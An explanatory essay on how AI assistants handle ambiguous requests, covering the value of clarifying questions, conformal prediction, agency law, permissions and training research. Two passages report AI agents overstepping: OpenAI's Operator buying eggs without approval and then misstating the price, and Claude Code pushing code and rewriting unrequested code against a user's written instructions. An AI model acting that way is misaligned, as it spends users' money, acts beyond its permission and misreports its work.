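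An answer can also be useful more than once. If the user asks for apples every week and always wants them from the same shop, a question with a 5-point penalty isn't worth asking for one errand, but the answer makes up for the penalty by the third. If the user chooses a shop based on their mood that day, the answer is of little use next week.

### What asking costs

Answering a question takes some of the user's attention. Someone who has just typed the request can reply in a second, but a question that arrives an hour later may interrupt other work. Questions also add up, because almost every request leaves something out. A user who has to answer one for each request may find it easier to do the task themselves.

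The form of a question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Pranav M R and colleagues describe a design assistant, A-MPQC, that accounts for the different effort required by free-response, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, and changes its approach as the user answers or rejects them. In the apples example, the user can fully answer "garden, corner shop or supermarket?" with about as much effort as a yes or no. A short question that covered the shop, the variety and the number of apples at once would be harder to write.

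The biggest drawback of asking may be the wait, especially if the user is away. Suppose the user sends the request and then joins a long video call, and the corner shop closes in an hour. If the assistant asks where to go and gets no reply in time, the best remaining option is the supermarket, worth 7.77, whereas acting at once would have been worth 8.00. Leaving aside the user's attention and any annoyance at the delay, asking is worthwhile if the chance of a reply within the hour is above about 10%. If both shops close in an hour, only the garden will be left, worth 2.69, and the assistant should wait only if the chance of a reply is above about 73%. The threshold is higher because the assistant loses more by waiting without a reply, even though it is equally unsure of the user's meaning in both cases.

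### When the answer leaves doubt

"Buy" is a clear answer to "buy or pick?", but it leaves two shops. Asking which one is then worth 10 − 8.75 = 1.25, more than the first question was worth. Suppose every question costs 1 point. Taken alone, "buy or pick?" isn't worth asking, since it brings in 0.86. But 64 times in 70 it leads to a second question that brings in 1.25 for a cost of 1, and with that included the plan comes out ahead by about 0.09. Pranav M R and colleagues make the general point that a question can be valuable for the later questions it makes possible. An assistant that judged each question only by its immediate effect would never start on this plan. (It would do better still to name all three places in one question, for a net gain of 1.)

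Answers can be ambiguous too, because they are also in ordinary language. Suppose the assistant asks "where from?", and everyone who wants the corner shop replies "the shop", but so does a quarter of those who want the supermarket. The rest name the supermarket, and those who want something picked say "the garden". This ambiguity reduces the value of the question from 2 to 1.71. After hearing "the shop", the assistant should assign the corner shop a probability of 24/34, or 71%, and going there has an expected value of 9.41.

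The assistant could ask "which shop?", but the reply might need clarifying too, a regress Lieber's housekeeper would also have faced. The assistant can stop asking even if some doubt remains, because there is less and less left to gain. The expected score is already 9.41 and the maximum is 10, so any number of further questions can add at most 0.59. If each question lowers the score by 1 point, the assistant should stop there and buy the apples at the corner shop.

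The assistant may not get to choose when to stop asking questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions using simulated users with varying patience, some of whom stopped answering before the model had finished. If the user might leave after any question, the assistant has a reason to ask the most valuable one first.

All these calculations use the assistant's own probabilities, so the assistants that most need an answer may be the least likely to ask. An assistant that is wrongly 99% sure of the supermarket, and gives the remaining 1% to the corner shop, will value a full answer at only 0.04 and will hardly ever ask. It will also place no value on learning about the farmers' market if it never considered that reading.

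### Calibrating the decision to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, propose a rule for asking that still works when a language model's confidence is badly off. In their main example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their system, KnowNo, proceeds as follows:

1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. The program labels them A to D and adds E, "an option not listed here".
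2. The model chooses among the letters. Its probability for each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because their probabilities depend heavily on how long they are.
3. The program keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose an assistant has 19 past grocery requests for which the user later confirmed the right reading. It ranks the scores it gave those right readings from highest to lowest. If the user wants the right reading kept at least 80% of the time, the assistant sets the threshold at the 16th score. For a new request of the same kind, the right reading's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places before,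 between or after the 19 old ones. It therefore has at least a 16 in 20 chance, or 80%, of being at least as high as the 16th score.

Let f be an option's score and ε the failure rate the user will accept. For each of N past cases, the method computes κ = 1 − f for the right option. It sorts these values from smallest to largest and sets q to the value in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. It then keeps every option with f ≥ 1 − q.

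The argument does not depend on the scores being good probabilities. If the model often gives right answers low scores, the threshold drops, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B, whatever they stood for. It still reached the 85% target for choosing the right action in a set of kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

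With the apples, a threshold of 0.3 would leave both shops, at 0.34 and 0.57, so the assistant would ask which one. A threshold of 0.4 would leave only the supermarket, and the assistant would buy there without asking, although the corner shop has the higher expected value. Conformal prediction accounts only for how often the right reading is kept, not for how bad each mistake would be. Ren and colleagues extend it to cases with several acceptable options, such as a request for a soda when either Coke or Sprite will do. But each option is still either acceptable or not, so the method can't represent the corner shop as slightly worse than the supermarket and the garden as much worse.

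### What the guarantee covers

The 80% in the grocery example is an average over requests like the past ones, which is a weaker guarantee than an 80% chance of success on each request. If 80 requests in 100 are clear and 20 are ambiguous, an assistant could meet the target by getting every clear one right and every ambiguous one wrong. The guarantee also no longer holds when requests change, for example if the past cases are all from winter and the tree is now full of apples.

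The basic result also holds only on average across the sets of past cases the assistant might have collected. Ren and colleagues want a guarantee for the set they actually have, so they make the threshold slightly more cautious. With 400 cases, this gives a 99% chance that their set is good enough to meet the target. Labelling that many took them an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones.

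Longer tasks need a further adjustment. If an assistant has an 85% chance of being right about each of the shop, the variety and the number of apples, and the mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only 61% of the time. KnowNo therefore treats a whole sequence of steps as one case and gives it the lowest score that any correct step received. The threshold set from these scores then applies to the whole task.

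Ren and colleagues tried the system on real robots. In one task, an arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked healthy food, knowing only some of that person's tastes. In the other, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, including the two bowls. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method, Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a fixed level. They set that level so that both methods would choose the right plan about equally often.

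| Method | Food sorting: tasks completed | Food sorting: trials with a request for help | Kitchen: tasks completed | Kitchen: trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 92% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 100% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Asking greatly increased the number of tasks the robots completed. KnowNo succeeded about as often as Simple Set while asking less, though it still asked in most trials. The researchers had designed the tasks to be ambiguous, and the language model dates from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current assistant would need to ask at home.

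In the kitchen, KnowNo chose the right plan 87% of the time, above its 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plan, since changing the threshold for asking can't stop it from dropping the right bowl. The guarantee also assumes that the description of the scene is accurate and that the person answers correctly.

KnowNo is also supposed to ask for as little help as possible, in the sense that it gives the shortest possible list of options on average, provided that the model's scores are true probabilities. Users probably care more about how often the robot interrupts them, which Ren and colleagues leave to later work. *LBAP* (2024), a follow-up, uses KnowNo as a baseline and tries to improve the scores by also considering whether each action is feasible. For example, an assistant that knows the corner shop is shut can drop it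 from the list, and may then not need to ask.

Option E is a useful precaution in case the model has missed a reading. When it passes the threshold and is correct, the person can supply an action that wasn't on the list. An assistant that asks only "corner shop or supermarket?" doesn't invite a user who wants the farmers' market to say so. A list of options may also steer the answer.

### What courts expect of agents

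Merchants and banks have long had to act on unclear orders from people far away, and English courts have had to decide who bears the loss when an order is read the wrong way. In *Ireland v Livingston*, decided by the House of Lords in 1872, a merchant had ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and refused to accept the shipment when they sent about 400. Lord Chelmsford said that if an order can bear two meanings and an agent adopts one of them in good faith, the person who gave the order cannot disown the result because he meant the other. He should have given the order in "clear and unequivocal terms". In a banking case in 1955, Mr Justice Devlin added that an agent who adopts a reasonable meaning is not in default just because the other meaning turns out to have better support.

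Later judges narrowed this protection. In *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), a Court of Appeal case about a letter of credit (a bank's undertaking to pay a seller), Lord Justice Robert Goff described the protection as available only "in very limited circumstances". He thought that an agent must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document, he said, it "may well be right" to ask the principal first "if time permits", especially with modern communications. This stops short of a flat duty to ask. In a 2001 case, Mr Justice Toulson explained that the agent's interpretation must be reasonable and that the agent must also have behaved reasonably in acting on it.

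The two approaches could lead to different results in the apples example. Buying at the corner shop is a reasonable reading, so under the 1872 rule an agent who did so in good faith would be safe. Under the 1983 approach, it would also matter that there were plainly two shops and that the agent could have texted the user. The change makes sense because asking had become quicker. A letter between Mauritius and England took weeks, and the price of sugar could move in the meantime, whereas a bank in 1983 could telephone. But an AI assistant's user may send dozens of small requests a day, so even quick questions can take up more attention than they would for a bank clarifying one large payment.

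The Arizona Court of Appeals (1970) reached a similar result before the English one did. A title company handling payments for a house sale was instructed to pay a husband's share to his wife in place of monthly child support. When the buyers paid off the whole sum at once, it was unclear what the husband would have wanted. American law also generally protected agents who misread an ambiguous instruction in good faith, but the court held that the company had a duty to call its principal once it faced the ambiguity.

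People who write unclear instructions can lose legal disputes over them. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits* discusses a letter of credit that listed the required documents in one section and 18 miscellaneous conditions further down. One condition mentioned two documents missing from the list. A second bank accepted the seller's papers without them, and the bank that had issued the credit then rejected the papers. The Court of Appeal held that the rejection was wrongful. International banking rules already required instructions to be "complete and precise" and discouraged excessive detail, but they didn't specify what should happen when instructions didn't meet that standard.

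Seymour (2009), in *Cooper v National Westminster Bank Plc*, reviewed most of these English decisions and applied them to a bank that stood to gain from the ambiguity. David Cooper, a tobacco trader, had paid £135,040 for a banker's draft worth €213,327, which the bank failed to post to him. In July 2003 his solicitors wrote asking for "the full amount" to be in his account, with interest. This could have meant the price he had paid or the draft's current value, about £149,000. Two weeks later the bank cancelled the draft and credited him with the price he had paid, plus £2,000 in interest and a £500 goodwill payment. This left the bank £11,452.18 better off than if he had collected the draft.

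An internal note showed that the bank knew the letter was ambiguous and which reading was profitable. Its managers referred the matter upwards and took legal advice, but nobody asked Cooper or his solicitors what they meant. Judge Seymour thought asking was "obviously" the right course, and ordered the bank to pay the difference with interest. Likewise, if a shop's AI assistant identified two readings of "some nice ones", and one earned the shop more, it would have an extra reason to ask the customer.

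## Acting on a guess

A user in a long video call can't answer questions, and many errands are too small to justify one. The assistant then needs a default, meaning what it does on a point the instruction leaves open when it does not ask. It could choose the option with the highest expected score, as in the payoff table for the apples, but it will rarely have sensible figures for every variety, bag size and delivery slot. Six simpler rules settle most of these details:

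- Follow the user's custom.
- Use the ordinary method.
- Prefer steps that someone can undo.
- Keep the quantity and the spending small.
- Tell the user which reading you adopted.
- Stop if new facts upset the guess.

Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, wrote short stories that illustrate several of these rules. In them, a perfectly corrigible servant called Cora works for a man called Prince and tries above all to keep him able to correct her mistakes. Harms invented her behaviour to convey what he means by corrigibility, so the stories are not evidence that a real system would act this way.

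### Custom and the ordinary method

Suppose the user buys the same bag of six apples from the supermarket nearly every week. The assistant can repeat that order, which settles the shop, the variety and the number.

The corner shop's slight lead in expected score is a weak reason to break the user's weekly habit of ordering from the supermarket. The scores are rough, so the assistant shouldn't trust them very far, and people often have reasons for their habits that an assistant knows nothing about. If the scores were reliable, the assistant would have no reason to add a bonus for habit, because the supermarket's prior already reflects the user's order history. A message that the user needs the apples within the hour would be a much stronger reason to switch.

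With a new user, the assistant has no established habits to follow and must rely on what people usually want. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to assume that a user's goals and preferences resemble those of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. This assumption works well for buying apples but badly for choosing presents. *Sorry, mom. The shopping bots suggested a bathrobe for Christmas* (Soper and Day, 2025) reports that when Bloomberg asked several shopping assistants what to buy a mother for Christmas, the top suggestion was a bathrobe. Only Amazon's assistant, Rufus, first asked about her interests and the price range. After learning that she liked classic films, it suggested a set of Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn films.

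The second rule is that the assistant should do the errand in the normal way. In one of Harms's stories, Prince tells Cora to do the laundry. She realises that a laundry service would save her enough time to earn back its price, but Prince isn't available to discuss it, so she washes the clothes herself and can raise the idea with him later. Similarly, an assistant asked to buy apples should buy a bag from the supermarket even if a crate from a wholesale market costs less per apple. Someone who asks for apples has probably accepted the ordinary consequences of getting them, such as a delivery van at the door and a small charge on the card, but hasn't thought about where to put a crate.

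The ordinary method will sometimes be worse than the alternative. But if the assistant mentions the alternative afterwards, the user misses its benefit on only one task and can choose it from then on.

### Steps that can be undone

When Prince tells Cora to make the house look nice, she can think of many things he might mean, so she asks and learns that he wants her to tidy and clean. She keeps asking questions until more would break his earlier instruction not to bother him so much. She then starts with changes that are easy to reverse, such as putting rubbish in a bin instead of incinerating it. In the next story, a crumpled sheet of paper she threw away turns out to be Prince's notes. He is angry, but he still has the notes.

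OpenAI gives its models a similar example. A user asks for help clearing out an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. In the recommended reply, the assistant offers to show the user the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails so the user can recover them.

With the apples, this rule conflicts with the rule about spending. Suppose the options are as follows:

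| Option | Cost | How to undo it | The user's custom? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick six from the garden | Nothing | Impossible | No |
| Buy six at the corner shop | £3 | Someone takes them back, if the shop agrees | No |
| Order six from the supermarket | £5 with delivery | The assistant cancels within an hour | Yes |

Picking apples from the tree is free but can't be undone. The supermarket order costs the most, but the assistant can fully reverse it for an hour. Neither cost nor reversibility should always decide the choice, which should depend on how much the user would lose. Losing six apples from a full tree is trivial, but stripping the tree a month before the fruit is ripe would waste the whole crop, which matters far more than a £5 refund. The better argument against picking six apples is that the user probably wants different ones, so the errand would fail even though it was free and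 harmless.

Who would have to undo an action also matters. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions the assistant can easily reverse over those that would require more work from the user. By that standard, an order the assistant can cancel is better than a bag the user might have to return to the shop.

A chance to cancel can change which guess is best. Suppose a purchase at the corner shop is final, while the supermarket allows an hour to cancel. The assistant places the supermarket order and sends the user a message. If the user sees it in time and wanted the apples from somewhere else, the assistant cancels and goes there, scoring 9 instead of 10 because of the delay. If r is the chance that the user sees the message in time, the expected score is:

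7.77 + r × (24 × 3 + 6 × 9) / 70 = 7.77 + 1.8r

The 3 is the improvement for users who wanted the corner shop (from 6 to 9), and the 9 is the improvement for those who wanted the garden (from 0 to 9). The supermarket overtakes the corner shop once r exceeds about 13%. This assumes the corner shop is still open when the user replies.

A cancellable order therefore gives the user much of the control that a question would, but the user has to reply only when the guess is wrong, which here is 30 times in 70. The user still gets some apples if they don't reply.

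Doing nothing can have effects that can't be reversed. Cora finds that Prince has left a candle burning in an empty room. She blows it out because he can relight it but can't recover the burnt wax, then tells him in case he had a reason for lighting it. Similarly, an assistant that waits for instructions until the only open shop closes can't undo the delay.

### Small quantities

Prince tells Cora to draw pictures of cats, using materials he has given her. She realises that she could draw more cats if she built a factory, but dismisses the idea as outside his instruction. After hours of drawing, it occurs to her that he may have wanted only a few pictures, so she checks whether to continue.

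Both mistakes come from maximising a quantity that the user left open. "Some apples" has no upper limit, so an assistant that tried to satisfy the request as fully as possible would never have a reason to stop buying. Starting small is usually safer because buying too few is easier to fix than buying too many. If six apples are too few, the assistant can order more, but if sixty are too many, most will rot.

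A sensible default is a small order that would still serve most people who make the request, which for apples might be a bag. The language models that handed over a single object when a user asked for "some" complied with the wording but exploited it. Ordering too little can also mean paying for delivery twice. If each delivery costs £2, someone who needs twelve apples for a pie and has to order a second bag would pay £4 in delivery and still have to wait for that bag. If the user has mentioned a pie, the assistant should buy enough apples to make it.

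### Telling the user, and stopping

A useful message states the guess and how to change it: "I've ordered your usual six apples from the supermarket, £5 with delivery. I can cancel until five o'clock." The user can check this at a glance. A message saying only that the apples are on their way would hide that the assistant had made a choice.

Messages also take up attention, though less than questions do. Prince complains that Cora keeps bringing him trivial news, such as the candle. She asks to talk, waits until he is free, and works out with him what deserves an interruption, what can wait for a natural opportunity, and what she should only write in her journal. They also set a date to review the arrangement. An assistant could log its usual apple order, mention a change of shop when the user next opens the app, and interrupt only for something like a tripled price.

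A guess also depends on circumstances that may change while the assistant is acting on it. Suppose the robot is walking to the corner shop when a supermarket van arrives with apples the user ordered last night. Buying more apples would fit the wording of the request, but the user almost certainly doesn't want them now, so the robot should turn back. If instead the corner shop has sold out, the robot can reconsider the supermarket, since the request could plausibly have meant that too, but it shouldn't buy pears, which the user never asked for.

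Stopping partway through a task can cause problems. Cora is painting Prince's car when he orders her to shut down, and she begins putting the brushes away while asking whether to stop at once or clear up first. Similarly, an assistant halfway through a checkout should make sure it doesn't leave the user with a charge and no delivery, unless the user has told it to stop immediately. A guess can also become outdated. OpenAI requires any grant of autonomy to include a timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new one. This would prevent an assistant asked for apples at lunch from having them delivered at midnight.

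### Permission to spend

An assistant may correctly guess what a user wants and still not have permission to buy it. For example, someone who asks an assistant to find cheap apples has asked for information. They may well buy the apples afterwards, but they haven't handed that decision to the assistant.

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes trying Operator, an OpenAI agent that used its own web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. To search, it needed his logins for grocery delivery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. Operator found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and he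 walked away from his computer.

A few minutes later, his credit card app notified him of a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19. A $7.99 delivery fee, $4 in service fees, a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee and 25 cents for a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards, and gave the price as $19.68. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI systems, dates the purchase to 7 February 2025.

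The purchase would have been just as unauthorised at $5.99. OpenAI had already designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any significant or irreversible action, including a purchase. OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent occasionally failed to ask. Operator failed to follow a rule it already had, so adding the same rule again would not have fixed the problem. Operator was an early preview, and one incident cannot show how often such purchases happen now.

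Bayes' rule alone doesn't prevent this error. Suppose 60% of people who ask an assistant to find the cheapest eggs would also be glad if it bought them. A given user would then probably want the purchase, but the other 40% would discover a charge they never agreed to. If the assistant stops with the eggs in the basket, the first group only has to press a button to buy them. Fowler gave permission to add eggs and check the total, but not to buy them.

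The coins in Lieber's soupmeat example were both a sign to buy and a limit on spending, but a saved credit card is neither. Fowler had given Operator his logins so that it could search, and they also gave it access to his saved card.

In "Get me some apples", "get" can naturally mean "buy", unlike "find". If the user has set the assistant up to pay for groceries, it can reasonably buy a normal bag at a normal price, but not a £60 hamper that includes apples.

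In November 2025, Soper and Day noted that retailers hadn't designed their websites to let third parties make purchases, and that many shopping assistants therefore just gave the user a link to the shop. A link is clumsy, but it leaves the purchase to the user.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, gives the agent more freedom while keeping a record of what the user approved. It stores the user's instructions in digital mandates, each with a cryptographic signature that lets anyone checking it detect later changes. If the user is present, the agent puts together a basket and the user signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. If the user will be away, they can sign an intent mandate in advance, which lets the agent complete a purchase that meets set conditions, such as a price limit and a deadline.

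Before joining the video call, the user could sign an intent mandate for apples delivered by six o'clock for up to £6 in total. This would allow the supermarket order but not the hamper. If the user and the shop later disagreed about what the user had authorised, they could consult the mandate. It would be less help in working out what the user meant, because it would also cover a bag of inedible crab apples. The assistant would still need to interpret the request within the mandate's limits.

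### The companies' written rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should handle these problems, and neither company wants its models to follow instructions literally. OpenAI asks them to consider intent and context as well as wording. One of its examples of what can go wrong is an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude, asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so offering only one could be too literal. A user who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a different argument, so rewriting the content would be too liberal.

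The documents differ somewhat on how to choose a guess. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, to ask when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. OpenAI tells its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess", state their assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When they are acting as agents and the user's goals are unclear, they should minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding could cause.

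In the apples example, the supermarket is the most plausible reading, at 57%. The corner shop is arguably the safer guess because it scores at least 8 whichever shop the user meant, although the chance to cancel could make the supermarket the better choice again. The difference shouldn't be exaggerated, because Anthropic also tells Claude to consider the user's deeper goals and unstated standards.

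Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between noticing something useful to do and doing it. Anthropic wants Claude to point out other bugs it finds while fixing the one the user asked about, but not necessarily to fix them. OpenAI says an assistant can advise a user on a difficult situation with a colleague, but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. An assistant that notices something useful to do should therefore tell the user about it rather than do it unasked.

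OpenAI requires a clear "scope of autonomy", which defines what the assistant may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. The scope can come from a product's design or from an agreement with the user. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London with everything booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and says it is assuming the user prefers non-stop flights. Once the user agrees to a scope, the assistant may not exceed it without approval, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for the permitted tools, the deadline and the maximum cost.

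OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date these rules for agents to September 2025 and mention no change to them in later updates, up to August 2026.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It sees a stronger case for rules where mistakes are severe enough that predictability becomes critical, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Spending a user's money seems to fit that description, so it might work best to set a fixed limit on the payment and leave choices within that limit, such as which variety of apple to buy, to the assistant's judgement.

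A strict scope also has a drawback. OpenAI warns that users who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. Someone who has approved forty bags of apples without looking may approve the hamper without looking too.

### Inferring too much

In *Sick of assumptions* (2026), freelance software engineer Sam King describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, goes beyond his literal instructions. King, who uses it every day, writes that he is autistic and says what he means, with no further request implied. When he told it to put a fix on a new branch (a separate line of work within a project) and said he would submit it for review the next day, it also pushed the code to the shared copy of the project. When he asks for one specific change, it often rewrites the surrounding code as well. He has made a keyboard shortcut for asking Claude Code whether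 he told it to do that and ordering it to undo the change.

King estimates that this extra help is unhelpful nine times out of ten, and harmful in three to five of those nine cases. He acknowledges that it sometimes catches something he missed. These are one user's impressions, and unwanted changes are probably easier to remember than welcome ones. But the behaviour he describes is close to what Claude should avoid according to Anthropic's document, and the company admits there that its models may not always follow it.

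King blames training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. He suspects that most raters reward an assistant for anticipating needs that the user didn't state. If so, an assistant could be right about users in general and still be wrong about him. In Bayes' rule terms, it has the wrong likelihoods. Many people who want their code pushed might say only "put the fix on a new branch", but King would say "push it", so when he doesn't say it, that is strong evidence that he doesn't want the code pushed. Assuming an average user by default makes this mistake more likely, and the obvious correction is to follow the individual user's custom.

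An assistant should also take an unrequested step only if more than a bare majority of users would want it. Suppose pushing the code saves 1 point of effort for a user who wanted it, and undoing the push takes 4 points of effort for a user who didn't. The assistant should push without asking only if more than 80% of the people who make this request want it to. Otherwise it can do what the user asked and offer to push the code. Users who want the push still get most of the benefit, and the others lose a few seconds.

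Better inference would solve only part of King's problem. He had written instructions telling the assistant to take him literally and to ask when it was unsure, and he reports that it broke those instructions to push the code. Operator also broke a rule it had been given. If an assistant may break its rules, the more dependable remedy is to withhold the access it would need to do so. Operator could not have bought the eggs without access to a saved card, and a coding assistant without permission to push can leave a fix only on the user's own machine.

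## Training and testing assistants on ambiguous requests

King blames human raters for teaching Claude Code to do more than he asked. The same kind of training could also teach an assistant to guess when it should ask. Suppose a rater compares two replies to "get me some apples". One is "I've ordered six from the corner shop", and the other is "Garden, corner shop or supermarket?" On the scores used earlier, the order scores 8 out of 10 on average. The assistant that asks can score 10 once the user answers, or 9 if asking loses it a point. A rater who saw the whole errand would therefore score asking higher, but a rater who sees only the first reply would probably favor the order, because the question has not yet produced any apples.

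Some raters surely do reward a good question, but assistants can also fail to learn when to ask for a reason that doesn't depend on raters. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers typically train and test deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports, on questions that leave nothing out. On such tasks, asking the user for more information can only waste time, so the agent never learns when asking would help.

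One remedy is to judge a question by what happens after the user answers it. Pranav M R and colleagues describe an earlier method by Zhang and colleagues, which simulates several users who each mean something different by the same ambiguous request. Each simulated user answers the assistant's question, and training favours the question whose answers best help the model work out what each user meant. Three more recent methods change the training signal in other ways.

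### Learning which question to ask

A trainer who wants to reward an assistant for recovering missing details has to know what is missing. Pranav M R and colleagues arrange this by starting with a complete request and hiding parts of it. Their task is image generation, and the training works as follows:

1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate details. Each comes with a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red.
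2. The program hides between one and 15 details, with the more important ones likelier to go. Another model rewrites the rest as a short, natural request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user, which is a language model that can see the full description, answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes its own description of the picture. A further model, acting as judge, checks what share of the hidden details it contains, and that share is the reward.
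5. The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request. Training reinforces what it did in the attempts that scored above the average for that request, and discourages what it did in the others.

Comparing each attempt with the average stops easy guesses from earning much reward. If almost any assistant would guess that the breakfast table is wooden, nearly all 32 attempts will include that detail, so it won't raise one attempt above another. A trainer could use the same method for groceries by starting with "six Gala apples from the supermarket by six o'clock", hiding the shop and the deadline, and rewarding the assistant for finding them out.

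The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the untrained version on 78 new images. With a simulated user who answered every question, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the training had improved the model's questions, not its guesses. The trained model's questions were also over 20 words longer on average, so part of the improvement may have come from asking for more details at once.

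The trained model was worse at deciding when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it usually asked too few and recovered fewer hidden details than when it had to ask one question per detail. Training had always fixed the number of questions, so the model had no practice choosing it. With impatient users, the version trained with the impatient simulated users mentioned earlier did no better than the version trained with patient ones, recovering 65.9% of the details compared with 69.1%.

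The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people. Each participant saw a picture, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered as many questions as they wanted, up to 15. With the trained model, the final description moved about twice as far towards a full description of the picture as with the untrained one, but both movements were small (0.035 and 0.018 on a measure where identical texts score 1). People using the trained model also answered fewer questions (2.8 on average instead of 4.9) and finished sooner, though they read and wrote more words.

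This is good evidence that skills learned from simulated users can carry over to real ones. But both models asked a question every turn until the participant stopped them, so the experiment tested what to ask but not whether to ask. The participants could also see the picture throughout, whereas someone who wants apples may have nothing that definite to check against.

### Rewarding the difference a question makes

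A question isn't worth asking if the answer can't change what the assistant does, as with "buy or pick?" in February. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that asks which airline the user prefers when both available flights are with the same airline.

CLEAT measures how much difference a question makes. It takes a conversation at some point, plays the rest of the task out with and without a particular question, and compares the results:

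value of question z = average result after asking z − average result after carrying on

Both branches start from the same conversation and hidden goal. In the "carrying on" branch, the agent can still ask its own questions, so z gets credit only for what it adds beyond what the agent would have done anyway.

The earlier formula for the value of a question assumes that the assistant uses the answer as well as possible, whereas CLEAT measures what a particular agent does with it. In one travel task, the user wanted "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied the phrase into a malformed search, while the trained model found an itinerary that satisfied it. A question about airlines is worth asking only if the agent can use such an answer. During training, the value of a question therefore rises as the agent gets better at using answers and falls as it gets better at completing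 tasks without them.

Huang and colleagues deal with this by training two things together, the agent and a small model called the controller, which predicts the value of each question:

1. A language model lists up to six pieces of information that might be missing.
2. The program plays the task out five times from the same point. The agent carries on in two of the runs. In two more it first asks a question chosen with a preference for those the controller rates highly, and in the last it first asks a different one.
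3. The controller learns to predict the measured differences. The agent learns to repeat choices that led to better results than carrying on did.
4. The next round uses the updated agent and controller.

Trying promising questions more often could push the agent towards asking them. To prevent this, the method weights each branch by how likely the agent was to choose it, divided by how likely the program was to include it. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. Otherwise, it lets the agent continue.

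Huang and colleagues compared CLEAT with the untrained model and twelve other methods, all using the small model Qwen3-4B. One of their tests, IN3, contains instructions labelled as either vague or clear. A decision counts as correct if the agent asks about a vague instruction or goes straight ahead with a clear one. A second measure gives the share of the missing details that the agent recovers, weighted by importance. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played the user and also acted as judge. The table shows the results for CLEAT and five of the alternatives, in per cent:

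| Method | Correct decisions to ask or proceed | Missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7 | 54.3 |
| Ask when the request looks ambiguous (CLAM) | 71.7 | 54.8 |
| Reward for the result of the whole task (GRPO) | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Reward for information gained (IG-Reward) | 66.7 | 53.7 |
| Imitation of example conversations | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| CLEAT | 84.0 | 67.6 |

GRPO rewards the agent for the outcome of the whole task, which someone rating a single reply cannot see. Yet it left the agent about as likely as before to ask at the wrong time, which complicates the argument about raters. One possible reason is that the agent might have done equally well without asking, so a good outcome doesn't show that the question helped. CLEAT's paired runs distinguish cases where the question helped from cases where it made no difference.

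CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings, but its margins varied a lot. In travel planning it scored 63.7%, against 50.5% for the next best method. On the Turtle puzzles it led by less than a point, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. In airline customer service, when the researchers chose training questions by how much information each would yield instead of by its predicted value, the success rate fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, below the 26.7% achieved with no guidance. The researchers suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed to do the job.

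CLEAT needs to replay the same conversation several times with a user whose goal stays the same. This is practical with a simulated user but hardly with a person, and Huang and colleagues did not test CLEAT on real users.

### Answering several readings at once

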